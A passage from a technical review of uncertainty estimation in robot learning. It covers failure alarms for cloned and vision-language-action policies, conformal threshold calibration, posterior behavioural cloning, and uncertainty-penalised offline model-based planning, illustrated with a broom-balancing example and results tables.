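Singh also altered the actions to test whether the RWM models retrained for the study used them. The alterations included substituting actions from another stretch of walking, substituting each action's average, and adding Gaussian noise to the true actions. Substituting actions from another stretch raised the error over eight steps by 228 per cent after 2,500 rounds of training and by 676 per cent after 10,000, so the models do depend on the actions. But all the recorded actions came from one policy, so, as with Hansen and Wang's shuffling test, the models could still respond wrongly to new actions. Singh's test measured only error, while Wen and colleagues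 measured whether the uncertainty rises.

Singh's high rank correlation comes from predictions that used the robot's own recorded actions, which are much easier to predict from than random ones. An agent that compares many possible actions will often consider some that no expert took, and disagreement between networks is weaker evidence in those cases.

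## When a cloned policy is unsure: asking for help, stopping and exploring

A cloned policy outputs an action in every state, even unfamiliar ones. If the robot also has an estimate of the policy's epistemic uncertainty, it can stop or hand over to a person when that estimate is high, and it doesn't need a dynamics model to do so.

In 2020, Di Palo and Johns introduced SAFARI, in which a robot in training requests more demonstrations when it meets situations unlike those in its recorded demonstrations. A year later, Hoque and colleagues introduced ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot asks a person to take over when a state is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely. It sets its thresholds for asking so that the number of requests stays within a set limit. Researchers now apply the same idea to *vision-language-action models*, large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into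 robot commands.

### How an alarm works

At each decision, the computer calculates an uncertainty score and compares it with a threshold. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the score over the last five decisions so that one unusual value doesn't set off the alarm. If the average exceeds the threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

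Stopping is safe only for some systems. A robot arm can hold still above a table, but the balancing broom falls when the pushes stop. Its tilt doubles in about four steps, so whoever takes over has to react within that time.

A low threshold causes constant interruptions, and a high one misses failures. Recording failures on a real robot can be costly or dangerous, so engineers often set the threshold from successful runs alone, using a method called *split conformal prediction*. Lee and Har use it as follows:

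1. The policy runs in familiar conditions until there are N successful runs.
2. The computer notes the highest score in each run and sorts these N values from lowest to highest.
3. For a permitted false alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th value, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

With 50 runs and α = 0.05, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest value. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The run sets off the alarm only if that score takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9 per cent.

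The argument works for any score, but a 5 per cent limit on false alarms requires at least 19 calibration runs. Several of the real-robot tests below used 10. With 10 runs, the best available threshold is the highest of the ten values, which gives a limit of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. These limits are averages over all the calibration sets an engineer might have recorded, so an unlucky set can lead to more false alarms.

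The guarantee does not cover missed failures. An alarm that used random numbers instead of the uncertainty score could still meet the 5 per cent limit, but it would catch only about 4 per cent of failures. Agia (2026) points out in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that a guarantee of catching failures would require recordings of failed runs too.

The guarantee also fails when conditions change, which is when an alarm is most useful. The ranking argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probabilities. If someone moves the camera or replaces a green cup with a black one, the scores may rise even in runs that succeed. The new run is then more likely to rank near the top, and the false alarm rate can rise far above 5 per cent.

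### Why a wide choice of actions is not ignorance

Diffusion policies and similar generative policies can produce a different action each time they run on the same image. As with an ensemble of dynamics models, only the disagreement between different policies that fit the demonstrations is epistemic, so using the spread of one policy's sampled actions as the uncertainty score would not capture epistemic uncertainty.

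Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left (−1) half of the time and on the right (+1) otherwise. A policy that has learned this perfectly has an action variance of 1. Every other well-trained policy gives the same action distribution, so the epistemic part of the variance is zero. A robot that stopped whenever its sampled actions differed would stop here, although both routes are good.

Noisy labels add to the spread in the same way. A generative broom policy trained on 400 steps of executed actions, with noise of σ = 0.3, reproduces that noise, which alone gives its actions a standard deviation of 0.3 at every tilt. The error in its learned gain is about 0.043, which adds an uncertainty of 0.013 at a tilt of 0.3 and 0.043 at a tilt of 1. Between those tilts, the uncertainty from the gain error more than triples, but the total spread rises only from 0.3003 to 0.3031, so a score based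 on the total spread would hardly change. This is another reason to record the intended actions.

### Comparing two policies

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure disagreement between policies without counting the spread they share. Their method applies to *flow-matching* policies, which turn random numbers into an action over several small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity that determines how the numbers change.

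The researchers fine-tune two copies of a policy on the same demonstrations in different random orders. They then run one copy and compare both copies' velocities at each intermediate point. This *velocity-field disagreement* rests on an exact formula for the KL divergence between the two action distributions:

KL = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · average of ‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two velocities at the same point, and s runs from 0 (random numbers) to 1 (finished action). If two policies draw steering commands from Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.1 and means 0.1 apart, the integral is 0.1²/(2 · 0.1²) = 0.5. If both policies choose left or right with equal probability, their velocities agree everywhere and the integral is zero. A simpler score is the average distance between actions sampled separately from each policy. It would be 1 for these two identical policies, because half of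 the pairs would be 2 apart and the other half would match.

Römer and colleagues tested the score as an alarm on a simulated block-pushing task, simulated household tasks with changes such as moved cameras and objects, and a real robot arm. The arm had to place a bowl on a plate, stack bowls, and put a Lego brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. They set each alarm threshold from 20 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on the real robot.

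*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures that an alarm catches and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The alarm based on velocity-field disagreement averaged 72 per cent balanced accuracy, 8 points more than the best alternative, a model of which camera images are familiar. It interrupted 19 per cent of successful runs, compared with 42 and 46 per cent for two methods that only detect unfamiliar images. If the 72 and 19 per cent figures cover the same runs, it caught about 63 per cent of failures.

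A second policy takes time to run. On the real robot, the standard version added 89 milliseconds to each decision and reached 73 per cent. Using four policies raised this to 78 per cent but added 251 milliseconds. Adding random noise to one policy's weights, instead of training a second policy, added 29 milliseconds and reached 68 per cent.

The same score can also help decide which demonstrations to request before the robot starts work. Römer and colleagues asked for more demonstrations of tasks with high disagreement and started each from the most uncertain of the available scenes. After 150 demonstrations, average success on the three real tasks was 47 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the best alternative way of choosing demonstrations.

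### Disturbing the weights of one policy

Lee and Har's method needs no second policy or further training. They make four altered versions of the policy by adding small random changes to some of the weights in the part that processes images and text. All versions start from the same random numbers, so any difference between their actions comes from the weights. The uncertainty score is the variance of the actions across the original and altered versions. The robot carries out only the original policy's actions.

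They tested this with π0.5, a large flow-matching policy, on 6,000 simulated runs that changed the objects' positions, their appearance, or the surroundings. The table also includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. The real-robot columns come from 50 attempts to put a black cup in a box, made by a policy trained with a green cup. Twenty of those attempts failed.

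| Score | AUROC, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | AUROC, real robot | Balanced accuracy, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed weights | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 | 0.825 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
| Distance to clusters of familiar data | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.822 | 0.733 |

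Disturbing the weights gave a higher AUROC than the variance of sampled actions in all 12 groups of simulated tests, as expected from the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. But the entropy of sampled actions, another measure of spread, did better than disturbing the weights in six of the 12. On the real robot, random network distillation, which only detects unfamiliar inputs, was clearly best. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity and failure are more closely linked when there is a single, fairly fixed task.

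The size of the disturbance also needs tuning. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose the real-robot value using 10 failed runs, so the method needed some failures, although setting the threshold did not. The alarms in simulation came fairly late, on average 56 per cent of the way through the failed runs, by which time the robot may already have dropped the object.

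### Measuring familiarity inside one policy

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) measures how close a new observation is to the demonstrations. It fits a Gaussian process to the numbers that a trained policy computes internally for each observation, and uses the variance of that process as the score. The calculation doesn't use the recorded actions.

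They tested two versions on ten simulated household tasks with SmolVLA, a relatively small vision-language-action model. One version reads the part of the policy that combines images, text and the robot's position, and the other reads the part that produces actions. To test asking for help, they replaced the human helper with a stronger policy trained on more demonstrations. For each score, they handed the most uncertain starting situations to the stronger policy and measured how much overall success improved, on a scale where 0 is no better than handing over situations at random and 1 is as good as choosing them with hindsight.

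| Score | Rank correlation with task failure | Handover, all tasks together | Handover, within each task | Within each task, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Familiarity, image and text part | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Familiarity, action part | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.06 | not reported |
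| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.82 | 0.52 | none | not reported |

The familiarity scores matched the disagreement of two policies but took much less computing time. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes with the image and text version and 38.8 minutes with velocity-field disagreement.

However, counting each task's demonstrations worked at least as well as either. Most of the apparent skill therefore came from identifying which tasks the policy had trained on. Within a task, no score helped much in choosing when to hand over. One reason is that the same starting situation often led to success on one attempt and failure on the next. After ten rounds of adding demonstrations, these differences between attempts from the same start accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

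The last column of the table comes from tests in which Keller and colleagues deliberately altered the inputs, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out the wrist camera. The scores were much more useful here, partly because the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of change. With a strongly reworded instruction, it succeeded in 58 per cent of runs and the ordinary policy in 13 per cent. But when something hid most of the target object, handing over to the stronger policy reduced success, because it did 9 points worse than the ordinary one. Mild image noise raised the wrist camera's familiarity score without reducing success.

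These results also help explain why the spread of sampled actions sometimes predicts failure. When the policy had no demonstrations of seven of the tasks, its sampled actions were more spread out on those tasks, and their entropy had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a lack of demonstrations. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, the correlation had fallen to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for velocity-field disagreement. The spread of actions can therefore indicate missing data by accident when the gaps are large, but it is much less reliable once they are small.

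### What noisy demonstrations do to the alarm

Adding action noise during recording should make a cloned policy less uncertain near the expert's path. In the broom example, policies trained on separate recordings disagree by the typical error in the gain, multiplied by the tilt. Consider recordings of 400 steps that store the intended actions, with a sensor error of 0.02. An alarm that goes off when the disagreement reaches 0.003 does so at a tilt of 0.17 without action noise, 0.39 with σ = 0.1 and 1.05 with σ = 0.3. The policy can recover from all of these tilts, so the noise prevents false alarms.

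This benefit can disappear if the threshold comes from the policy's own successful runs. Without action noise, about one in twenty 100-step runs contains a tilt above 0.2, so conformal calibration sets the threshold near the disagreement at that tilt. Training on noisier demonstrations lowers the disagreement and the threshold by the same factor, so the alarm still sounds at about 0.2. A draught that tilts the broom by 0.3 would cause a false alarm even though the policy had learned to recover from it.

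The engineer can avoid this by including such disturbances in the calibration runs. Noisy demonstrations then help with familiarity scores, which rise steeply outside the recorded states and level off at a maximum. If the demonstrations only reach a tilt of 0.17 but the calibration runs reach 0.7, the score is already near its maximum at 0.7, so the threshold has to be high and the score barely separates a tilt of 0.7 from a tilt of 2. If noisy demonstrations reach 0.7, the score stays low up to that tilt, and the threshold can be low.

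A low uncertainty score is dangerous if the recordings contain recoveries that the policy did not learn. Keller and colleagues warn that low variance at a recorded observation doesn't show that the policy can act successfully there. In the earlier example of the expert whose hand trembles with persistent noise, the policy learns to correct tilts far too weakly and only just keeps the broom from falling. An uncertainty score based on familiarity is still low, because the recordings cover a wide range of tilts. Disagreement between policies trained on different recordings of this expert is also low, because they share the same bias.

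A monitor that checks what the robot actually achieves can catch some of these cases. Agia describes an experiment, first published in 2024, with an alarm that measures how abruptly a policy's plans change between decisions. The alarm caught 44 per cent of failures in which the robot mostly kept steadily to a wrong plan. Adding a model that analysed video of the robot's progress raised this to 93 per cent but also increased false alarms by 7 per cent.

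None of the studies described here varied the action noise in the demonstrations and measured the effect on these scores. In the closest test, Keller and colleagues suddenly moved the joints of a simulated arm by 0.1 radians during a run. The probability that a moment after the disturbance had a higher score than a moment in an undisturbed run was between 0.85 and 0.88 for velocity-field disagreement and the two main familiarity scores. To find out whether noisy demonstrations make the alarm safer, researchers could repeat this test with policies trained with and without action noise and check whether the runs with low scores recover.

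### Using uncertainty to explore

A robot that is unsure can try a wider range of actions and learn from the results instead of stopping. Many robot policies start with behaviour cloning and then improve through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning can fail if the cloned policy never tries an action that would work. For example, if the expert turned left all three times a state appeared in the demonstrations, the cloned policy may always turn left there, even though three examples don't rule out that the expert sometimes turns right.

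*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training the policy to cover every action the expert might plausibly take. It starts with the case where the expert chooses from a fixed number of actions. If every mix of actions is equally plausible before seeing any demonstrations, the probability of an action in a given state is the number of times the expert took it there plus one, divided by the number of visits to that state plus the number of possible actions. With two possible actions and three visits, all left turns, the policy turns left with probability 4/5 and right with probability 1/5. After 98 visits, all left turns, the probability of turning right falls to 1/100.

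For continuous actions, suppose the expert's action in some state has an unknown mean and a known variance v. Before any data, the mean has a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each observation adds 1/v to the precision, which is one divided by the variance. After T observations the precision is 1 + T/v, so the variance of the unknown mean is

1/(1 + T/v) = v/(v + T)

The policy should add this to the expert's own variance, for a total of v/(v + T) + v. The table gives standard deviations for v = 0.04, which means the expert's actions have a standard deviation of 0.2.

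| Observations T | Uncertainty about the mean | Expert's own spread | Total spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.200 | 0.280 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.223 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.201 |

The uncertainty about the mean disappears with more data, but v remains, including any part of it that comes from noisy labels.

For real robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with an ensemble of simple predictors, each trained on a random resample of the demonstrations. They then train one diffusion policy on the original states, adding fresh Gaussian noise to each action label according to how much the predictors disagree in that state. The policy learns to reproduce the spread of these noisy labels. Like label errors, this noise adds no new states or recoveries to the data.

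Adding the same noise everywhere would also widen the choice of actions, but it would harm the policy in states where it already chooses well. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of states and actions, mixing a little of the posterior policy into the cloned one keeps behaviour cloning's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the mixed policy needs about A + H times as many samples as the expert to find one of the expert's less common actions, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps in the task. With 10 actions and 50 steps, that factor is 60. With uniform noise, the factor must grow almost in proportion to the number of demonstrations to keep the same guarantee.

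They tested the method on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. After cloning, each policy practised the task, and the computer learned to estimate each action's value from the successes and failures. The robot then sampled several actions at every step and carried out the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Training | Before practice | After 1,000 practice runs | After 2,000 practice runs |
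|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 22.2 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Same label noise in every state | 20.9 | 43.1 | 47.6 |
| Label noise matched to uncertainty | 23.5 | 55.1 | 63.4 |

The gains were smaller on three single-task problems from another simulator. On one of them, uniform noise did slightly better after 1,000 runs, at 77.9 per cent against 75.0. In a test on a real robot, the policies learned to put toy corn in a pot from 10 demonstrations. After 100 practice runs, ordinary behaviour cloning improved from 3 successes in 20 attempts to 5, and the new method improved from 7 to 13.

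Most of the wider policy's benefit came from having more actions to choose from after practice, rather than from practising more varied actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues showed this on a lifting task by varying separately which policy was used for practice and which for the final test. Using behaviour cloning for both succeeded in 68.1 per cent of runs. Practising with behaviour cloning and then choosing among the wider policy's actions succeeded in 82.7 per cent, about the same as using the wider policy throughout. Practising with the wider policy and then choosing among behaviour cloning's actions succeeded in 29.4 per cent.

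### How longer training can narrow what a policy solves

Training a policy for longer can also reduce its useful variety. *Beyond Validation Loss* measures this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts from the same starting situation succeeds, averaged over starting situations. This is the ordinary success rate when k = 1, and a large k measures the share of situations that the policy can solve at all.

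Suppose an early version of a policy succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts from one of two starting situations and 30 per cent from the other. Its average success rate is 40 per cent, and its pass@10 is about 99 per cent. A later version always succeeds from the first and never from the second. Its average success rate rises to 50 per cent, but its pass@10 falls to 50 per cent.

The same pattern appeared in policies trained on single tasks with 200 demonstrations each and in a large policy trained on 65 tasks. Pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger k, and it often fell while average success was still rising. Further training made the policies more reliable in starting situations where they already did well, but worse in harder ones.

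The likely cause is that the policies fit their particular demonstrations too closely. *Beyond Validation Loss* trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations and compared their actions on the same new observations. Their predictions became more similar at first, then diverged as training continued. The error on new observations also grew most where similar demonstrations were scarce. The disagreement between policies, which many alarms use, therefore depends on training time as well as on the data.

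The loss of variety affects later learning. On a needle-threading task, two versions from the same training run had similar average success, but the earlier one had a higher pass@k. Each version then generated new runs, and a fresh policy was trained on the original demonstrations plus the successful runs. This fresh policy averaged 37.1 per cent success when the runs came from the earlier version and 32.1 per cent when they came from the later one. On a real block-pushing robot, the version trained for 46 passes through the demonstrations beat the one trained for 200 by 10 per cent on average success and 20 per cent on pass@5, though the test had only 20 starting situations with five attempts each.

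Posterior Behavioral Cloning kept pass@10 higher than ordinary training did in these experiments, but it lowered average success on some tasks. Wagenmaker and colleagues had found no such drop. *Beyond Validation Loss* suggests that some of the altered actions don't suit the unaltered image they are paired with. For example, if a gripper has to enter a narrow hole, an action two millimetres to the side is wrong however uncertain the policy is. Generating new images and actions together avoided this mismatch and kept both measures high on most tasks.

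## Planning only where the dynamics model can be trusted

A planner uses a dynamics model to predict the results of many possible actions, then chooses the action with the best predicted result. Some planners do this at every step. Others train a policy in advance, with reinforcement learning on trajectories that the model generates. Either way, the planner will choose a bad action if the model wrongly predicts a good result for it.

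### Why planners choose the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good actions. The model's value estimates have a typical error of 0.1 for the 90 actions that resemble the expert's, and of 1 for the 10 that nobody has tried. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, one of the 10 untried actions has the highest estimate about 99 per cent of the time, and that estimate is on average about 1.5 too high. A wider search that includes 100 untried actions raises the average overestimate to 2.5.

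The broom example shows how a planner can abandon an action that works. Training on clean recordings can produce the false model a = 0.34, b = −0.23. At a tilt of 0.1, this model correctly predicts that the expert's push of −0.07 reduces the tilt to 0.05. It also predicts that a push of +0.14 would bring the broom fully upright, so the planner chooses that push instead. But the real broom is already leaning in that direction, so the push increases its tilt to 0.26, and the next planned push increases it to 0.69.

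An agent that keeps practising would correct this mistake, because the fall becomes new training data, as Henaff, Canziani and LeCun point out in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (2019). An agent trained only on a fixed set of recordings gets no such data, so the mistake remains.

### Ending trajectories that become uncertain

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, prevent the planner from using uncertain predictions. Their method works as follows:

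1. The computer trains four dynamics models on the same recordings, with different starting weights and the data in different orders.
2. For any state s and action a, it measures the largest disagreement between two models:

   disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

3. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the state and action count as unknown. An imagined trajectory that reaches them ends there with a low reward.
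4. The computer trains a policy on the imagined trajectories.

The threshold is the average disagreement on the recorded data plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The policy can therefore use states and actions that never occurred in the recordings, as long as the models' disagreement on them stays within the threshold.

Suppose the broom has a tilt of 0.1 and the planner evaluates not pushing (u = 0). With 400 recorded steps and action noise of σ = 0.1, the ideal formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.0026 for the next tilt. This is below a threshold of 0.01, so the planner can use the action. With σ = 0.01, the uncertainty is about 0.018, so the planner rejects the action. If the predictions of four models scattered by these amounts, their largest disagreement would average about 0.005 and 0.037 respectively, and the decisions would be the same.

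Allowing an action means only that the planner may rely on the prediction. Here, the model correctly predicts that the tilt will grow to 0.12, so the planner will choose a different action.

### How the loss depends on unknown territory

Kidambi and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best possible one. Let each reward lie between −R and R, with γ discounting later rewards as before. Then

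return of best policy − return of learned policy ≤ 2R/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ] + 4γR/(1 − γ)² · α + other terms

T is the number of steps before the best policy first enters unknown territory, and α is the largest model error in known territory, measured as a total variation distance. The other terms cover errors in the distribution of starting states and imperfect training of the policy.

The first term is the loss due to caution. Once the best policy enters unknown territory, it might receive a reward of R at every step, while MOReL assigns it −R. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this term is 181 if the best policy enters unknown territory after 10 steps, 73 after 100 steps, 1.3 after 500 steps, and zero if it never does. Apart from a logarithmic factor, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this kind of loss in the worst case.

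Action noise can postpone that moment. The best broom policy pushes by −1.2x, which cancels the whole tilt, so any remaining tilt comes from the draught and has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the recordings have σ = 0.01, predictions for this policy become too uncertain at tilts above 0.076, which occur about once every 8 steps. With σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.43, or almost nine standard deviations, so the policy almost never exceeds it.

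The second term makes the bound too loose to be numerically useful. For the broom, an error of 0.01 in the predicted tilt corresponds to an α of about 0.08. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the second term is then about 3,200, but no policy can lose more than 200.

### MOReL's results with Gaussian noise

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated walking and running tasks, using data collected with and without added action noise. The data without added noise were a million steps from a partly trained policy. The noisy data sets were the same size, with 40 per cent of the steps from the original policy, 40 per cent from the same policy with Gaussian noise, and 20 per cent from a policy that acted at random. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over five training runs.

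| Task | No added noise | Mixture with σ = 0.1 | Mixture with σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3709 ± 159 | 4027 ± 314 | 2828 ± 589 |
| Hopper | 3642 ± 54 | 3653 ± 52 | 3648 ± 148 |
| Ant | 3663 ± 247 | 3329 ± 270 | 3693 ± 33 |
| HalfCheetah | 6028 ± 192 | 6026 ± 74 | 5892 ± 128 |

In Walker2d, the score was slightly higher with the smaller noise and much lower with the larger noise. The Hopper score barely changed, and the four tasks show no common pattern.

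This comparison does not isolate the effect of action noise, because the noisy data also included steps from the random policy. The original policy's actions may already have been random, since the noise was added to actions sampled from that policy. If so, the data without added noise would also show the effects of different actions. The researchers also tuned the threshold separately for each data set by running policies in the actual task, which could have hidden differences between the data sets.

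Random actions alone were a poor source of data. When an untrained random policy collected all the data, MOReL scored only 1,290 in Walker2d and 2,354 in Hopper. As with the grid data in Gaggar and colleagues' robot-arm tests, wide variation did not make up for a lack of data near competent behaviour.

Behaviour cloning performed much worse on the mixtures. Its Hopper score was 1,330 without added noise, 221 with the σ = 0.1 mixture and 285 with the σ = 0.3 mixture. Cloning copies the random policy's actions along with the rest of the data.

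### Subtracting a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let imagined trajectories continue through uncertain states, but at a cost:

penalised reward = reward − λ · u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The planner can choose a plan with a few uncertain steps if the expected gain is large enough.

Suppose the broom's tilt is 0.1, the recordings were made at σ = 0.01, and the planner minimizes the size of the predicted next tilt plus λ times the uncertainty. The best push, −0.12, has an uncertainty of 0.013, so an uncertainty threshold of 0.01 would rule it out. With λ = 1, the planner chooses this push because its total is 0.013, compared with 0.054 for the expert's push of −0.07. With λ = 10, it chooses about −0.077, close to the expert's push.

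The guarantee for MOPO requires that u is never smaller than the model's true error and that λ is large enough to convert this error into lost reward. The penalised return is then never higher than the real return, so improving it raises a floor under real performance. For every policy π,

return of learned policy ≥ return of π − 2λ · total expected uncertainty along π's path

The factor of 2 appears because the penalty subtracts the uncertainty once, and the model may also underestimate π's return by up to the same amount. Uncertainty should be low for the policy that collected the data, so the learned policy should do almost as well as that policy or better.

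No available estimator is certain to meet the guarantee's condition. MOPO's experiments use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, which mainly estimates aleatoric uncertainty. A perfectly trained broom ensemble would predict 0.05 for every action, so the penalty would be the same for all of them and would not affect the choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which trains policies for real robots, penalises epistemic uncertainty instead.

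In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) repeated this kind of training for a simulated four-legged robot with several values of λ. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model's imagined trajectories but visited more uncertain states. As λ increased, the imagined reward fell and came closer to what the policy earned in the simulator.

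Yu and colleagues suspected that MOPO needs varied actions in its data. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, MOPO averaged 29 across three simulated tasks with data from a single partly trained policy, and 53 with data from a policy's whole training history. But MOReL averaged 72 with the single-policy data and 61 with the training-history data, so more varied data does not help every cautious planner. The two kinds of data also differ in the states they cover, as well as in the actions.

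### Learning to drive from recorded traffic

Henaff and colleagues used a similar penalty to train a driving policy from 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings of a motorway. The recordings contain 5,596 vehicle trajectories, about two million steps in total. The actions are acceleration and changes in steering.

The researchers first trained a model to predict the surrounding traffic and the car's own movement. They then used this model to train a policy to stay in lane and keep its distance, with a penalty for uncertain predictions. They measured uncertainty as the variance between the model's predictions under different dropout masks. Because this variance changes smoothly with the actions, they could calculate how to adjust the policy to reduce it.

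In the test, one car followed the learned policy while all the others replayed their recorded paths. A run succeeded if the car reached the end of the road section without colliding or leaving the road.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained in the model with the penalty, three versions | 69–75% |
| Trained in the model without the penalty | 0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 7% |
| Constant speed and direction | 16% |

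The policy without a penalty exploited the model's errors. Its predicted driving cost was 0.05, better than the 0.13 for the policy with a penalty, but its uncertainty score was 1,081, compared with 0.4. The gap was so large that even a rough uncertainty estimate from dropout could separate the two policies.

Nobody added noise to the drivers' actions, but differences between thousands of drivers may have provided some of the variation that noise would have. The other cars could not react to the test car, which probably made the test harder, since real drivers would have tried to avoid a collision.

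Longer imagined trajectories improved the policy because the penalty could then discourage actions that lead to unfamiliar states only several steps later. But errors build up over a long trajectory, so an alternative is to stop it once the predictions become unreliable.

### Cutting imagined trajectories short

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) adjusts the length of each imagined trajectory to the model's uncertainty. The agent alternates between collecting real experience and practising in its model. Each imagined trajectory starts from a recorded state and stops when the ensemble's predictions disagree by more than a threshold. The agent learns from the steps before that point and receives no penalty for stopping.

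A bound explains why length matters. Suppose each reward is at most 1 in size and the model's error within the trusted region is at most Δ per step, again measured as a total variation distance. Ignoring discounting, the imagined return over n steps can exceed the real return by at most

2Δ · (1 + 2 + … + n)

With Δ = 0.01, this is 1.1 for 10 steps and 101 for 100 steps, so a trajectory ten times as long has a bound about 90 times as large. Frauenknecht and colleagues report faster learning and better final performance than earlier methods of this kind on standard simulated tasks.

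In the proof, the comparison stops when either the imagined or the real trajectory leaves the trusted region. In practice, the planner can check only the imagined one. This approximation fails if the imagined trajectory drifts back to familiar states when the real one would not, as in the image-based models that Berger and colleagues studied. The planner may then never stop the imagined trajectory.

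Zymla and colleagues used truncation earlier, while training the dynamics model. Their model learns by predicting up to 32 steps ahead from its own previous predictions. Early in training, the later predictions in each sequence are poor and take computing time, so the method runs at least four steps and then stops once the uncertainty passes a threshold. As the model improves, the sequences get longer.

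The method was as accurate as training on all 32 steps and used 72 per cent fewer prediction steps. The researchers got equally good results when they replayed the same schedule of lengths without measuring uncertainty. The benefit therefore came from starting short and gradually increasing the length, and the uncertainty estimate was a way to find a suitable schedule automatically. The final robot policies were not clearly better.

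### How cautious a planner should be

A threshold that is too strict keeps the planner close to the expert even when better actions exist. With σ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.01, the planner is limited to pushes between −0.161 and −0.119 at a tilt of 0.2, but the best push is −0.24. The strongest permitted push leaves a tilt of 0.079, only slightly better than the expert's 0.10. With σ = 0.1, the best push is well within the permitted range.

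Kidambi and colleagues measured the effect of the threshold in Hopper. Each threshold in the table is a multiple of the largest disagreement in the recorded data. The predicted score comes from the cautious model, which ends trajectories at unknown states.

| Threshold | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1315 | 2082 |
| 0.2 | 2480 | 3244 |
| 0.5 | 3075 | 3360 |
| 1 | 3543 | 3596 |
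| 5 | 3246 | 3028 |
| None | 3656 | 2810 |

At the strictest threshold, the policy scored poorly, and the model predicted an even lower score. Without a threshold, the model predicted its highest score, but the actual score was lower than with most of the thresholds. An intermediate threshold gave the best result.

Finding that threshold required running policies in the actual task, which may be impossible or dangerous when a method is supposed to learn from recordings alone. Yu and colleagues also set λ by hand and note that it should be larger if the estimator understates the error. A single λ can correct estimates that are too small by a constant factor, but Singh found that the factor varied with prediction length.

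An agent trained with a well-chosen penalty can still move away from its data. Yu and colleagues trained a policy to jump while running, using recordings of a simulated runner learning to run. The best recorded trajectory scored 1,809 on the new task. With the penalty, MOPO scored 4,017, and the same kind of planner without it scored 2,971. However, the recordings covered the runner's whole training, so they were much more varied than one expert's demonstrations.

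### Errors that the estimate misses

Cautious planning cannot remove every harmful error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the reverse of their true order. For tasks with a finite number of states and actions, it proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable when policies can vary continuously. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where every policy has the same value, either in the model or in reality. The result holds even among policies close to the best one.

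The wrongly ranked policies may differ by very little, so the paper also derives a *safe horizon* within which large reversals cannot happen. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest one-step error, measured as a total variation distance. To rule out reversals in which both the model and reality prefer opposite policies by more than 1, it is enough that

1/(1 − γ) ≤ 1 + 1/√δ

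The left side is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps, and with δ = 0.0001 it is 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

This theorem concerns the model's actual errors, regardless of its uncertainty estimate. A threshold or penalty based on that estimate fails when the estimate is low but the error is large. The earlier ensemble of broom models, which learned from resampled clean recordings and favoured small coefficients, is an extreme case. At a tilt of 0.1, its members all wrongly predict that a push of +0.14 brings the broom upright, so their disagreement is zero at the action the planner prefers.

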